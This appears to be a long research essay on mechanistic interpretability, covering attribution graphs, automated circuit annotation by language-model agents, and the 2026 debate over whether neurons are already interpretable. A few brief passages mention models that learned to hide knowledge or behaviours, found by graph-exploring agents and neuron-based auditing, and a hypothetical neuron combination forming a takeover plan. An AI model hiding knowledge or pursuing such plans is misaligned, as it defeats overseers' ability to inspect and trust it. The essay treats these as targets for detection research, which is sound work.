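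Choosing among analogies is also difficult, because several fit. Under recurrent processing theory, consciousness requires signals to loop back to earlier areas, which seems to rule out a standard language model. Under attention schema theory, a system reports a simplified model of its own attention. Some of the results from Gurnee's team fit this theory too. For example, the word "thinking" appears in the J-space when the language model holds a concept in mind. Dehaene and Naccache argue that rival theories offer fewer concrete suggestions about what to look for, which is a reason to prefer their global workspace theory for guiding experiments even if the data fit other theories equally well.

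The team had to drop parts of the workspace theory to apply it to a language model. Recurrent loops sustain the workspace in the brain, but a language model has no such loops within a single pass. The original theory also included dedicated neurons, whereas the J-space shares its neurons with everything else. Learning from the analogy therefore meant requiring some parts of the theory to match, but not all of them.

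A poorly chosen borrowed concept can mislead a field for some time. The "attention" in language models takes its name from psychology, which encourages people to read attention weights as a record of what the model considered. Barez and colleagues recount the dispute over this reading. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that very different weights could often produce the same prediction.

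In the workspace project, people had the idea of borrowing the theory. The paper credits Wes Gurnee and Jack Lindsey with the J-lens and its connection to conscious access, and Lindsey and Nicholas Sofroniew with proposing experiments based on the workspace theory. Dehaene acknowledges help from Claude Opus 4.8 with the first draft of the commentary. These credits don't establish whether a model could have made the same connection. One could test this by giving a model trained before July 2026 the early J-lens results and asking it which theories apply and which of their predictions will fail. The model could easily guess the workspace theory from the 2023 survey, so its answer about which predictions will fail would be more informative.

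## Attribution graphs: a new object assembled from existing parts

ACDC, the search program from 2023, finds circuits made of attention heads, but one head may do many unrelated jobs. Once researchers could extract features that were easier to interpret, they began to build circuits from those instead. The best-known result is the attribution graph, which maps how strongly features influenced each other and the output for one prompt. Anthropic published two companion papers about it in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al.) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al.) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was then selling.

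### Making the effects add up

Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which contain the neurons and process the information at each position. SAEs describe the activations at one point in the model but not the computation that links one point to the next. If a "Texas" feature in an early layer affects a "say Austin" feature in a later one, part of the effect passes through neurons in between. The size of that part depends on what else is active, so nobody can say what share of the result is due to "Texas".

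Ameisen's team solved this with transcoders. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder receives the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. Its features can therefore stand in for the neurons. In the team's cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones:

a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l)

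Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) lists the strengths of the features that read from it, and ŷ(l) is the predicted output of the layer's neurons. E and D are the encoder and decoder weights. Training reduces the prediction error, summed over all layers, plus a tanh-based sparsity penalty. Templeton's team had found that a tanh penalty made SAE features less interpretable, but combined with JumpReLU it gave slightly better error and sparsity than the alternatives.

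The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token. The team then replaced the MLP layers with transcoders to create a "replacement model". For a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half the prompts in a set that excluded easy cases.

That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular answer, so the team makes two adjustments for each prompt. It adds an error node wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real output, to supply the difference. It also freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from each earlier one, and the denominators of the normalisation steps, which rescale the activations. The frozen model now gives exactly the original output, and its features affect one another linearly. The effect of feature s on feature t is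 its strength multiplied by a weight:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The total input to a feature is the sum of these effects. In an example with invented numbers, "Texas" has strength 2 and a weight of 0.6 to "say Austin", "say a capital" has strength 1.5 and a weight of 0.4, and an error node contributes 0.2. "Say Austin" then receives 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.0, so 60% of its input comes from "Texas".

Influence also travels along longer paths. If the output "Austin" gets 70% of its input from "say Austin" and 20% directly from "Texas", the total influence of "Texas" is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.62. For the whole graph, the team takes the absolute values of all the effects and scales them so that the inputs of each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting table, the influence over paths of every length is:

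B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The team removes the nodes with the least influence on the output. This typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold, while the share of the behaviour the graph explains falls by only 20%. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

In the last step, researchers manually group features that play the same role into "supernodes". In a prompt about an acronym, for example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but all that mattered was that the word starts with D. The team tried to automate the grouping with clustering algorithms but found none that covered all the cases it needed.

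### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin". "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin" features, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

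The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested this account on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but "say a capital" hardly changed. They then replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain.

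This circuit was easy to guess in advance, but the team was more surprised by how Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet. After a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second that ended in "rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also inserted the feature for a word of their choice at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found such planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

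These experiments test the graphs only coarsely, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and reported the layer range with the largest effect. In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's influence scores for pairs of features with how much removing the first feature changed the second, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. But the same change had increasingly different effects in the frozen model and the real one over many layers. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but each hypothesis needs its own test.

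### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

Frozen attention causes some of the failures. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". It finds the earlier "Sally" because that word follows "Aunt", but the graph omits this step and shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and led to the prediction. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise omits how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer.

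In other cases the error nodes dominate. The team asked Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a model may give a wrong answer because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features.

The features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Supernodes partly make up for this, but they require more manual work and lose some information.

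The gap in attention could be the hardest to close. An attention pattern depends on pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. With 235 active features at each, one pair of positions has about 55,000 combinations. Ameisen's team suggests dictionary learning for attention layers as one remedy, which would again apply a known method to a new part of the model.

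Lindsey and colleagues conclude that if the method found no dangerous mechanism in a model, that would be only weak evidence that the model had none.

### Where the parts came from

Nearly everything in an attribution graph existed by October 2024:

- Frozen attention dates from 2021, when Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic separated the question of where an attention head reads from the question of what it moves. With the first held fixed, the second is linear.
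- Attribution patching dates from 2023. It estimates the result of activation patching by multiplying the change in a component's value by the slope of the output score. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all components at once.
- Sparse feature circuits, from Samuel Marks and colleagues in March 2024, applied such estimates to SAE features and included error nodes.
- Transcoder circuits followed in June 2024. Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders and frozen attention to compute a graph for each prompt. Xuyang Ge and colleagues developed a similar method that year.
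- Crosscoders, which Anthropic introduced in October 2024, are sparse dictionaries whose features extend over several layers.

Ameisen and colleagues write that their way of building graphs is "essentially the same" as Dunefsky's. The four differences they list are cross-layer features, a pruning method that considers the whole graph, error nodes and a better visual interface. Lindsey and colleagues call the interface one of their most important contributions beyond earlier work.

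The cross-layer transcoder is the most original technical part, although it combines a transcoder with a crosscoder. It shortens explanations considerably. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version reduced that chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but may hide real steps. The ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph does not show.

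Attribution graphs also work without this part. Ameisen and colleagues say that ordinary transcoders or even single neurons can give useful results, and *ADAG* (2026) presents a system that automatically traces and describes circuits of neurons. The advance therefore came mostly from recombining existing parts. It kept the existing ontology, with features as the units, and added a way to use it to explain particular answers from a commercial model.

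The timing fits this reading. Anthropic's papers came only nine months after Dunefsky's transcoder circuits and five months after crosscoders. At least two other groups had already built similar graphs on a smaller scale.

Labour mattered more here than it did for superposition. *Circuit Tracing* has 27 authors, and the work included training very large transcoders and designing software to explore the graphs. Copying the method takes far fewer resources. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, takes about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor. Anthropic says two of its research fellows developed the open-source library for finding circuits, with two of the original authors as mentors. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations,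 including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

The method was still widely used in 2026, but Lindsey and colleagues doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term abstraction and expect to publish significantly different methods.

### Handing the reading to language models

Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph. Much of this time goes into grouping features, and several teams have since automated that step. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts.

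Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use an even simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, first describes each feature, much as in standard automatic labelling. It then sorts the 50 most influential descriptions into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or drops groups. Annotating a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features costs about five cents, and annotating one with 585 features costs about 60 cents.

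The team compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated, all from Gemma 2 2B. In one test, a language model is given the description of a group and ten feature descriptions, and has to pick the feature that belongs to the group. In another, it is given ten passages and has to pick the five that activate a feature in the group.

| Grouping | Correct feature | Correct passages |
|---|---|---|
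| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The feature test favours GPT-5 mini because it formed its groups by comparing the same kind of descriptions. People may group features by their role in the prompt, as with the three "Digital" features, and the descriptions may not reflect that role. GPT-5 mini and people tie on the passage test, which is fairer.

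The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely. On arithmetic, however, the groups were too coarse to show the known structure. The pipeline ignores the connections between features, so it groups the parts of a circuit but doesn't show how they interact.

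Patel and colleagues also ran the pipeline on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. A larger model, GPT-5.4, rated how interesting the graphs were, and the researchers read the top ten and found two interesting. In one, the passage described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and river features were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model then named a fork of the Flathead River. Annotating this many graphs by hand would have taken at least 1,000 hours, at one to two hours per graph, whereas the pipeline's grouping cost roughly $50.

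People still supplied much of the judgement. The researchers wrote several pages of instructions for GPT-5 mini, explaining, for example, that a feature representing California differs from one that makes the model say "California". They also wrote the criteria for deciding which graphs were interesting.

Other systems let an agent explore the graph itself. The agent in *Circuit Oracle* answers questions by following connections through an attribution graph. It roughly matched or outperformed specialised methods that don't use the graph on three safety-related tasks, including uncovering knowledge that a model had learned to hide.

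### Can agents explain a circuit and test the explanation?

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) studied a harder task on a different kind of circuit. Their agent, HyVE, receives an already located circuit of attention heads and MLP layers and must explain what each component does. It observes the component, proposes a hypothesis, and writes and runs code to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, with at most three attempts in total.

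The benchmark contains 84 small transformers with 163 components. Their designers trained them to follow known programs, so the correct explanations are available. The agent assigns each component one of five roles and describes the whole circuit's task.

| Model behind the agent | Correct role | Correct task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
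| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, since an agent that always chose the most common role would be right 44% of the time. The agents' failures are more informative. In a sample of 17 components, the three strongest models almost always formed hypotheses that followed from their observations. Most failures came later, when an agent designed a test that didn't check the whole hypothesis or wrote code that crashed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests but often couldn't run them. Stronger models have come out since, and coding errors are probably the easiest of these failures for them to avoid.

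Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude explained eight of the ten components correctly and the other two partly. Gemini, which had been best at identifying the task on the benchmark, explained only one correctly and got seven wrong, so success on small artificial circuits is a poor guide to success on real ones. Gemini often treated a signal that merely correlated with the answer as a cause.

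The agents found it easier to propose what a component does than to test the proposal properly. These results are evidence against the expectation that ideas will be the last thing AI can supply, at least for small ideas. But each hypothesis was about a single component in a circuit that someone else had located, and none required a new kind of explanation.

### Could an automated researcher have combined the parts?

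The case for early automation is stronger for attribution graphs than for superposition. Researchers had wanted circuits of readable parts since 2020, they knew what prevented them from tracing features through MLP layers, and all the main components of the method had already been published.

Ameisen and colleagues describe eight main design decisions. If each had three options, there would be 6,561 combinations, far too many to try blindly. But only the choice of transcoder and how many layers it covers require new training, so there would be nine training runs. On Gemma 2 2B, these would take about 1,900 processor hours if each run takes as long as the cross-layer version. An agent could have tried the options for the other six decisions on the same trained networks.

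An agent would also have had useful scores to optimise, such as the team's measure of the share of influence that passes through features rather than error nodes. Switching from ordinary to cross-layer transcoders improved this kind of measure more than any other change of method, so the agent could have discovered their advantage by trial and error.

The same scores would not have revealed the problem with attention. Error nodes guarantee a correct output, and freezing attention adds no error nodes, so the "Aunt Sally" graph could score well while omitting the explanation for the model's answer. Ameisen's team recognised the failure because earlier research had explained how models complete such prompts. To catch it, an agent would have needed to check its graphs against that research or against experiments that change the attention patterns.

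Choosing the goal also took judgement. Earlier circuit research had mostly looked for the components behind a whole task, but Ameisen's team concentrated on single prompts. It accepted a known gap in how the method handles attention so that effects would be additive, and it put work into an interface before it had a good measure of whether people understood the graphs. An agent told to build readable graphs of features for single prompts would have started with several of these decisions already made.

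Apart from engineering, attribution graphs are the advance discussed so far that AI could most plausibly automate early. They weaken the claim that the field's main advances all came from new concepts. But there is still no direct evidence that AI can combine existing parts in this way. In the studies by Patel's and Khan's teams, people designed the workflow and chose the units of explanation, and the AI systems carried out the methods they were given.

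## The 2026 challenge to superposition: a human idea tested with AI agents

Researchers built sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they believed that single neurons are too mixed to interpret. Nick Cammarata helped spread that belief as a co-author of *Zoom In*, but he took it back in 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published on 15 October, he argues that people can understand most neurons as they are, and that he and others misread the best-known evidence for superposition. He calls all this a working hypothesis.

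A person had the central idea, and AI agents helped test it on far more neurons than people could have studied by hand. Whether or not Cammarata is right, the case shows how people and AI agents divide conceptual and experimental work in current research.

### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata had seen the images for the cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times. In a passage quoted by *I Can See Everything*, a review of the essay and the reactions to it, he recalls asking himself for the first time what one thing the neuron might detect. Within a few seconds, the answer seemed obvious. It was a V shape, which the pointed face of a cat shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he told MIT Technology Review that this took about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying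 the model.

*Zoom In* had considered a shared property and rejected it. The new reading is more than a clever description of cats and cars because it also fits other images, including pool tables, which nobody would have predicted from the label "cats and cars". Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces, and notes that rounded shapes push the neuron's activation the other way.

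These images show that the shape matters, but they don't rule out other factors. According to Head Topics, Cammarata clarified in a 30 October revision that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. Olah and colleagues used stricter tests for curve detectors, such as rotating the image and building the neuron by hand. The same tests could show whether plain V shapes are enough to make this neuron fire.

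Cammarata also withdraws the other famous example, the circuit in which a car feature spreads over several dog neurons. He and Chris Olah found it in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to use. But Cammarata now says no later neuron uses that combination. If so, the network isn't storing the car feature there, since superposition is only useful when a later layer can recover the feature. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

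### Branches instead of packing

Cammarata proposes replacing superposition with "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows related offshoots during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron was an arbitrary mixture.

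Superposition allows a neuron's meanings to be unrelated, as long as they rarely occur together, while recursive generalization predicts that each new meaning will be close to an earlier one. To check this, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 in its original form and tracked the least readable neurons he could find. He reports that the new meanings they acquired were close to ones they already had.

He lists several other reasons why a neuron may look polysemantic:

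- The tool is poor. One neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs, but it was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had only looked at the preceding text.
- The explanation is poor. A neuron in a frontier language model fired on "pr", on some web addresses in base64 and on some Bengali. Decoding the addresses revealed more "pr" words, and translating the Bengali pointed the same way.
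- The network learned badly, because of its architecture or training data.

Cammarata blames bad learning for the worst part of InceptionV1, its last layer, where he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and reports that 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. Larger versions split these coarse concepts among several neurons.

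This result seems to conflict with the toy models, in which a shortage of space produced superposition, but both can be correct. Most of the toy models used features that occurred independently of one another, so the network had no coarser concept to use instead. Photographs of a hatchback and an estate car have much in common, so a network loses little by merging the two. The toy models may describe a situation that is rare in photographs.

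### What the audits counted

The most widely repeated figures concern language models.

| Audit | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons that were interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

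Cammarata started the 2023 project at OpenAI. In the Qwen3-32B audit, which he calls preliminary, about another 7% of the poles had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. GPT-2's neurons hardly go below zero, so each has in effect a single pole. In many newer models, a neuron multiplies two readings of its input x:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

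g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. If the first reading is 3, a is about 5.7 when the second reading is 2 and about −5.7 when it is −2. The neuron then adds a times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so its positive and negative poles push the model in opposite directions. The two poles can respond to quite different text.

*I Can See Everything* objects that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Among other differences, the two figures come from different models and use different units. In the Qwen3-32B audit, a neuron with one job at each pole counts as two successes, even if the jobs are unrelated. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have two clean poles.

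The measures differ too, even between the two audits of GPT-2 XL. The 2023 project relied on automatic labelling, so a neuron could have a single meaning and still fail because its description was bad. The 2026 audit tested whether a neuron had one main meaning, which is an easier standard to meet. A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Better tools and a looser standard could both explain it, but we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

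Cammarata warns against relying on one score, because the result depends on what counts as a single thing and on how many of a neuron's weaker activations are included. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to people around him and to his supporters' hats.

### What people did and what agents did

Cammarata found the V shape by looking. He also retrained the vision models and spent many months studying neurons and circuits. He traces the older idea of recursive generalization to a forgotten subsection of *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper he wrote with Gabriel Goh and others. None of these steps is known to have come from an AI system.

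Hindustan Times says that he worked "alongside modern AI tools" on the second audit of GPT-2 XL, but it is unclear from this who judged each neuron. Auditing more than a sample required such help because GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 25 working years to read them all.

The role of agents is clearer in the technical paper that Goodfire had promised, which appeared on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Cammarata, studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Research agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team then tested with a judge model in three ways:

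- Given a description, the judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations word by word. Using the simulated values in place of a disabled neuron repaired 73% of the damage that was possible to repair.
- The descriptions made it possible to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

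This is a much stricter standard than a plausible label, but an incomplete description can still pass. Suppose half the test passages activate a neuron, and the description covers only 90% of those. A judge who always follows the description and makes no mistakes on the random text will score 95%, although a tenth of the neuron's activity remains unexplained. The third test is even worse at finding omissions, because a description can pass it by capturing any one of the neuron's meanings.

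Tigges and colleagues also changed the question from whether the texts that activate a neuron resemble each other to how the neuron is connected. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations into "modes" with similar connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that dominated, though the researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

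In this project, agents formed and tested many small hypotheses, each about a single neuron. People had already chosen the neuron as the unit of analysis and decided what a good description had to predict. The automated work on attribution graphs divided the labour between people and agents in the same way.

### The dispute over "one meaning"

Some readers outside the field greeted the essay as a historic breakthrough, but specialists were less enthusiastic. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines too loosely what counts as a single meaning, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. *I Can See Everything* quotes a commentator who says that Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on large sparse autoencoders, considered the essay "fine", but it gives no reasons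 for his view.

*The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, unintentionally shows why Nanda's objection is serious. It describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things, and proposes that they are all made in Italy. An inventive reader can find a link like this for almost any short list, and language models are very good at finding them. The link should count only if it predicts new cases, for instance that the neuron also responds to Italian shoes but not to shotguns made elsewhere.

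Real neurons raise the same difficulty. Tigges and colleagues describe one that usually responds to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same letters, so one could say the neuron has a single meaning based on spelling, or two unrelated meanings.

Cammarata replies that this is nearly the wrong question. He now thinks of neurons as "control flow", so what matters is which signals a neuron lets through and which it blocks. If several meanings share a neuron, the network probably treats them alike, and people should try to understand why.

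Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic tested a related idea in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), they used the J-lens to examine what each neuron adds to the model's output, rather than what makes it fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This independently supports the idea that neurons are readable, but it doesn't settle the original complaint. One neuron adds "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a single meaning if judged by its output, even though it responds to two unrelated subjects that anyone monitoring a model for hacking would want to tell apart.

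Someone could test how loose the standard is by adding together the activity of two unrelated neurons, presenting the sum to the agents as a single neuron and counting how often they give it one main job. The 2016 study of word senses used artificially merged words in much the same way. Tigges and colleagues did compare neurons with random directions, but a random direction has no known pair of meanings for the agents to recover.

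### Completeness, scale and the residual stream

Nanda's other objection is that even if people understand part of what a neuron does, they can hardly guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a dangerous combination might involve many more than two neurons.

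Cammarata expects the problem to get easier as the work proceeds. He compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle, where placing each piece limits where the others can go. He also reports that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. He suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that claim "highly speculative".

Evidence on scale is mixed. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the part of the model they tested, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons kept rose about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore proportionally cleaner, but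 someone explaining a single word must read more neurons. A small rise in average loss can also hide serious damage in rare situations, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

The choice of test text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Interpretability should help to anticipate behaviour in situations that nobody has seen before, where a description that works on ordinary text may fail.

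None of this rules out superposition elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that it probably occurs in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Simple counting supports the first claim. The residual stream of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 dimensions, and 307,200 neurons write to it. If even one neuron in a hundred writes something distinct, those neurons' directions have to overlap. So features could overlap in the residual stream, where researchers train many of their sparse autoencoders, even if they don't overlap in the neurons.

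Neurons were useful but limited in practical tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons for safety tasks. The selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as had earlier sparse autoencoders. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

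### If Cammarata is right, and if he is wrong

If the essay is right about neurons, the field misdirected much of its effort for years because of one of its most influential concepts. The researchers responsible had excellent taste by any ordinary standard, and some of them had found the curve detectors in the same network. Human judgement would then be a poor benchmark for deciding whether AI is ready to form concepts. Copying that judgement would also be risky, because a language model trained on the field's papers would have picked up the assumption that the cat-and-car neuron is a textbook mixture, while a model given only the images would not.

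It also seems likely that a current AI system could have found the V shape. Automatic labelling already means asking what a neuron's examples have in common, and an agent could have tested the answer on new images. But nobody had doubted the accepted answer enough to ask again. Doing so takes judgement, though of a more modest kind than inventing superposition required.

Better tools also helped. Recursive generalization was published in 2021, but Cammarata had not yet watched neurons grow during training, which has since become easier. Other groups were also returning to neurons before his essay. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features and used them to trace circuits. This suggests that someone would soon have challenged the old view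 anyway, which supports the account in which ideas follow from better instruments and larger models.

If the essay is wrong, the most likely reason is that the "one main job" criterion is too easy to satisfy. In that case, the agents produced thousands of plausible descriptions without testing whether the neurons have single meanings, and auditing more neurons by the same criterion would only make the mistake look better supported. Someone would have to devise a stricter criterion to correct it, and in these studies people gave the agents their criteria.

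## Whether frontier models need new concepts, trained interpreters or neither

If Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable as they are, researchers may already have the units they need to explain frontier models. Outsiders can't yet tell, as testingthewaters notes, because AI companies don't publish their models' architectures.

The argument that AI's help will come late depends on the assumption that understanding frontier models requires concepts nobody has. Some researchers who are dissatisfied with today's concepts are looking for a better ontology. Others train language models to describe activations, hoping that computing power can replace human concepts. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now prioritize safety work that doesn't depend on a complete explanation.

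### A paradigm in crisis

Lee Sharkey, one of the three people behind Conjecture's early work on sparse autoencoders, wrote *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* in 2025. He uses Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences develop, in which scientists normally solve puzzles within a paradigm, a set of shared assumptions about what exists and how to study it. When too many results don't fit those assumptions, the field enters a crisis, which lasts until researchers adopt different ones.

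Sharkey argues that interpretability inherited its paradigm from neuroscience and earlier research on neural networks. In the first wave, people assumed that neurons were the basic units. Polysemantic neurons didn't fit that assumption, but the superposition hypothesis explained them. The second wave has its own anomalies, including feature absorption and disagreement between training runs. Even a perfect dictionary would also leave out how the weights compute one feature from another, because it describes activations, which are the products of the network's mechanisms.

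If the diagnosis is right, interpretability may be harder to automate. Puzzles within a paradigm usually come with agreed standards of success, so an AI agent can work on them by trial and error, but in a crisis researchers disagree about the standards too. However, Kuhn's scheme is easier to apply to the past than to the present, and the faults of SAEs could still turn out to be ordinary puzzles. Sharkey also has a stake in the answer because he helped develop one of the proposed replacements.

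### Weights, curves and sparse connections

That replacement is parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights into parts instead of dividing its activations into features. The parts must add up to the original table of weights:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ

They should also be simple, and only a few of them should matter for any one input.

The pentagon network from the toy models illustrates the idea. Its table W has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. Splitting W by column gives five parts, each with one column of W and zeros everywhere else. When only feature 1 is present, h = Wx depends on a single part, and removing the other four doesn't change h. Splitting W by row instead gives two parts, and both matter for almost every input. The columns therefore give the shorter explanation, and they match the features the experimenters chose.

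In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Sharkey describe a way to find such parts automatically. A small network estimates how much each part matters for the current input. Training then weakens the supposedly unimportant parts at random and penalises any change in the output, so a part counts as unimportant only if the network works without it. The method recovered the five columns of the pentagon network. Like the toy models, this result shows that the approach works when people know the answer, but it is little evidence that it would work on a frontier model. The preference for few parts could also make the method merge two mechanisms that usually operate together, because one combined part gives a shorter explanation, much as absorption does in an SAE.

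Other researchers still study activations but doubt that a list of separate directions describes them well. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. To do this, the model must track how many characters the current line contains. The activations for successive counts lie along a curve that winds through about six dimensions. Sparse features also describe this curve, but they cut it into about ten overlapping stretches.

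The curve makes the next step easier to understand. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. If the model stored the character count c and the line width w as points on a straight line, the head would compute something like c × w, which grows with both numbers whether or not they are close. If the count is instead at angle a on a circle and the width at angle b, the result is cos(a − b), which is largest when the two angles match. Rotating the count's circle by the angle that represents five characters makes the result largest when five characters are left. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the team found heads that work on this principle.

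Someone with only the features, ten for the count and ten for the width, would need to explain 100 pairs of them to describe the same comparison, which is a good reason to treat the curve as the unit of analysis. But the team knew from the task which quantity to look for. A curved representation of something nobody suspects would be much harder to recognise.

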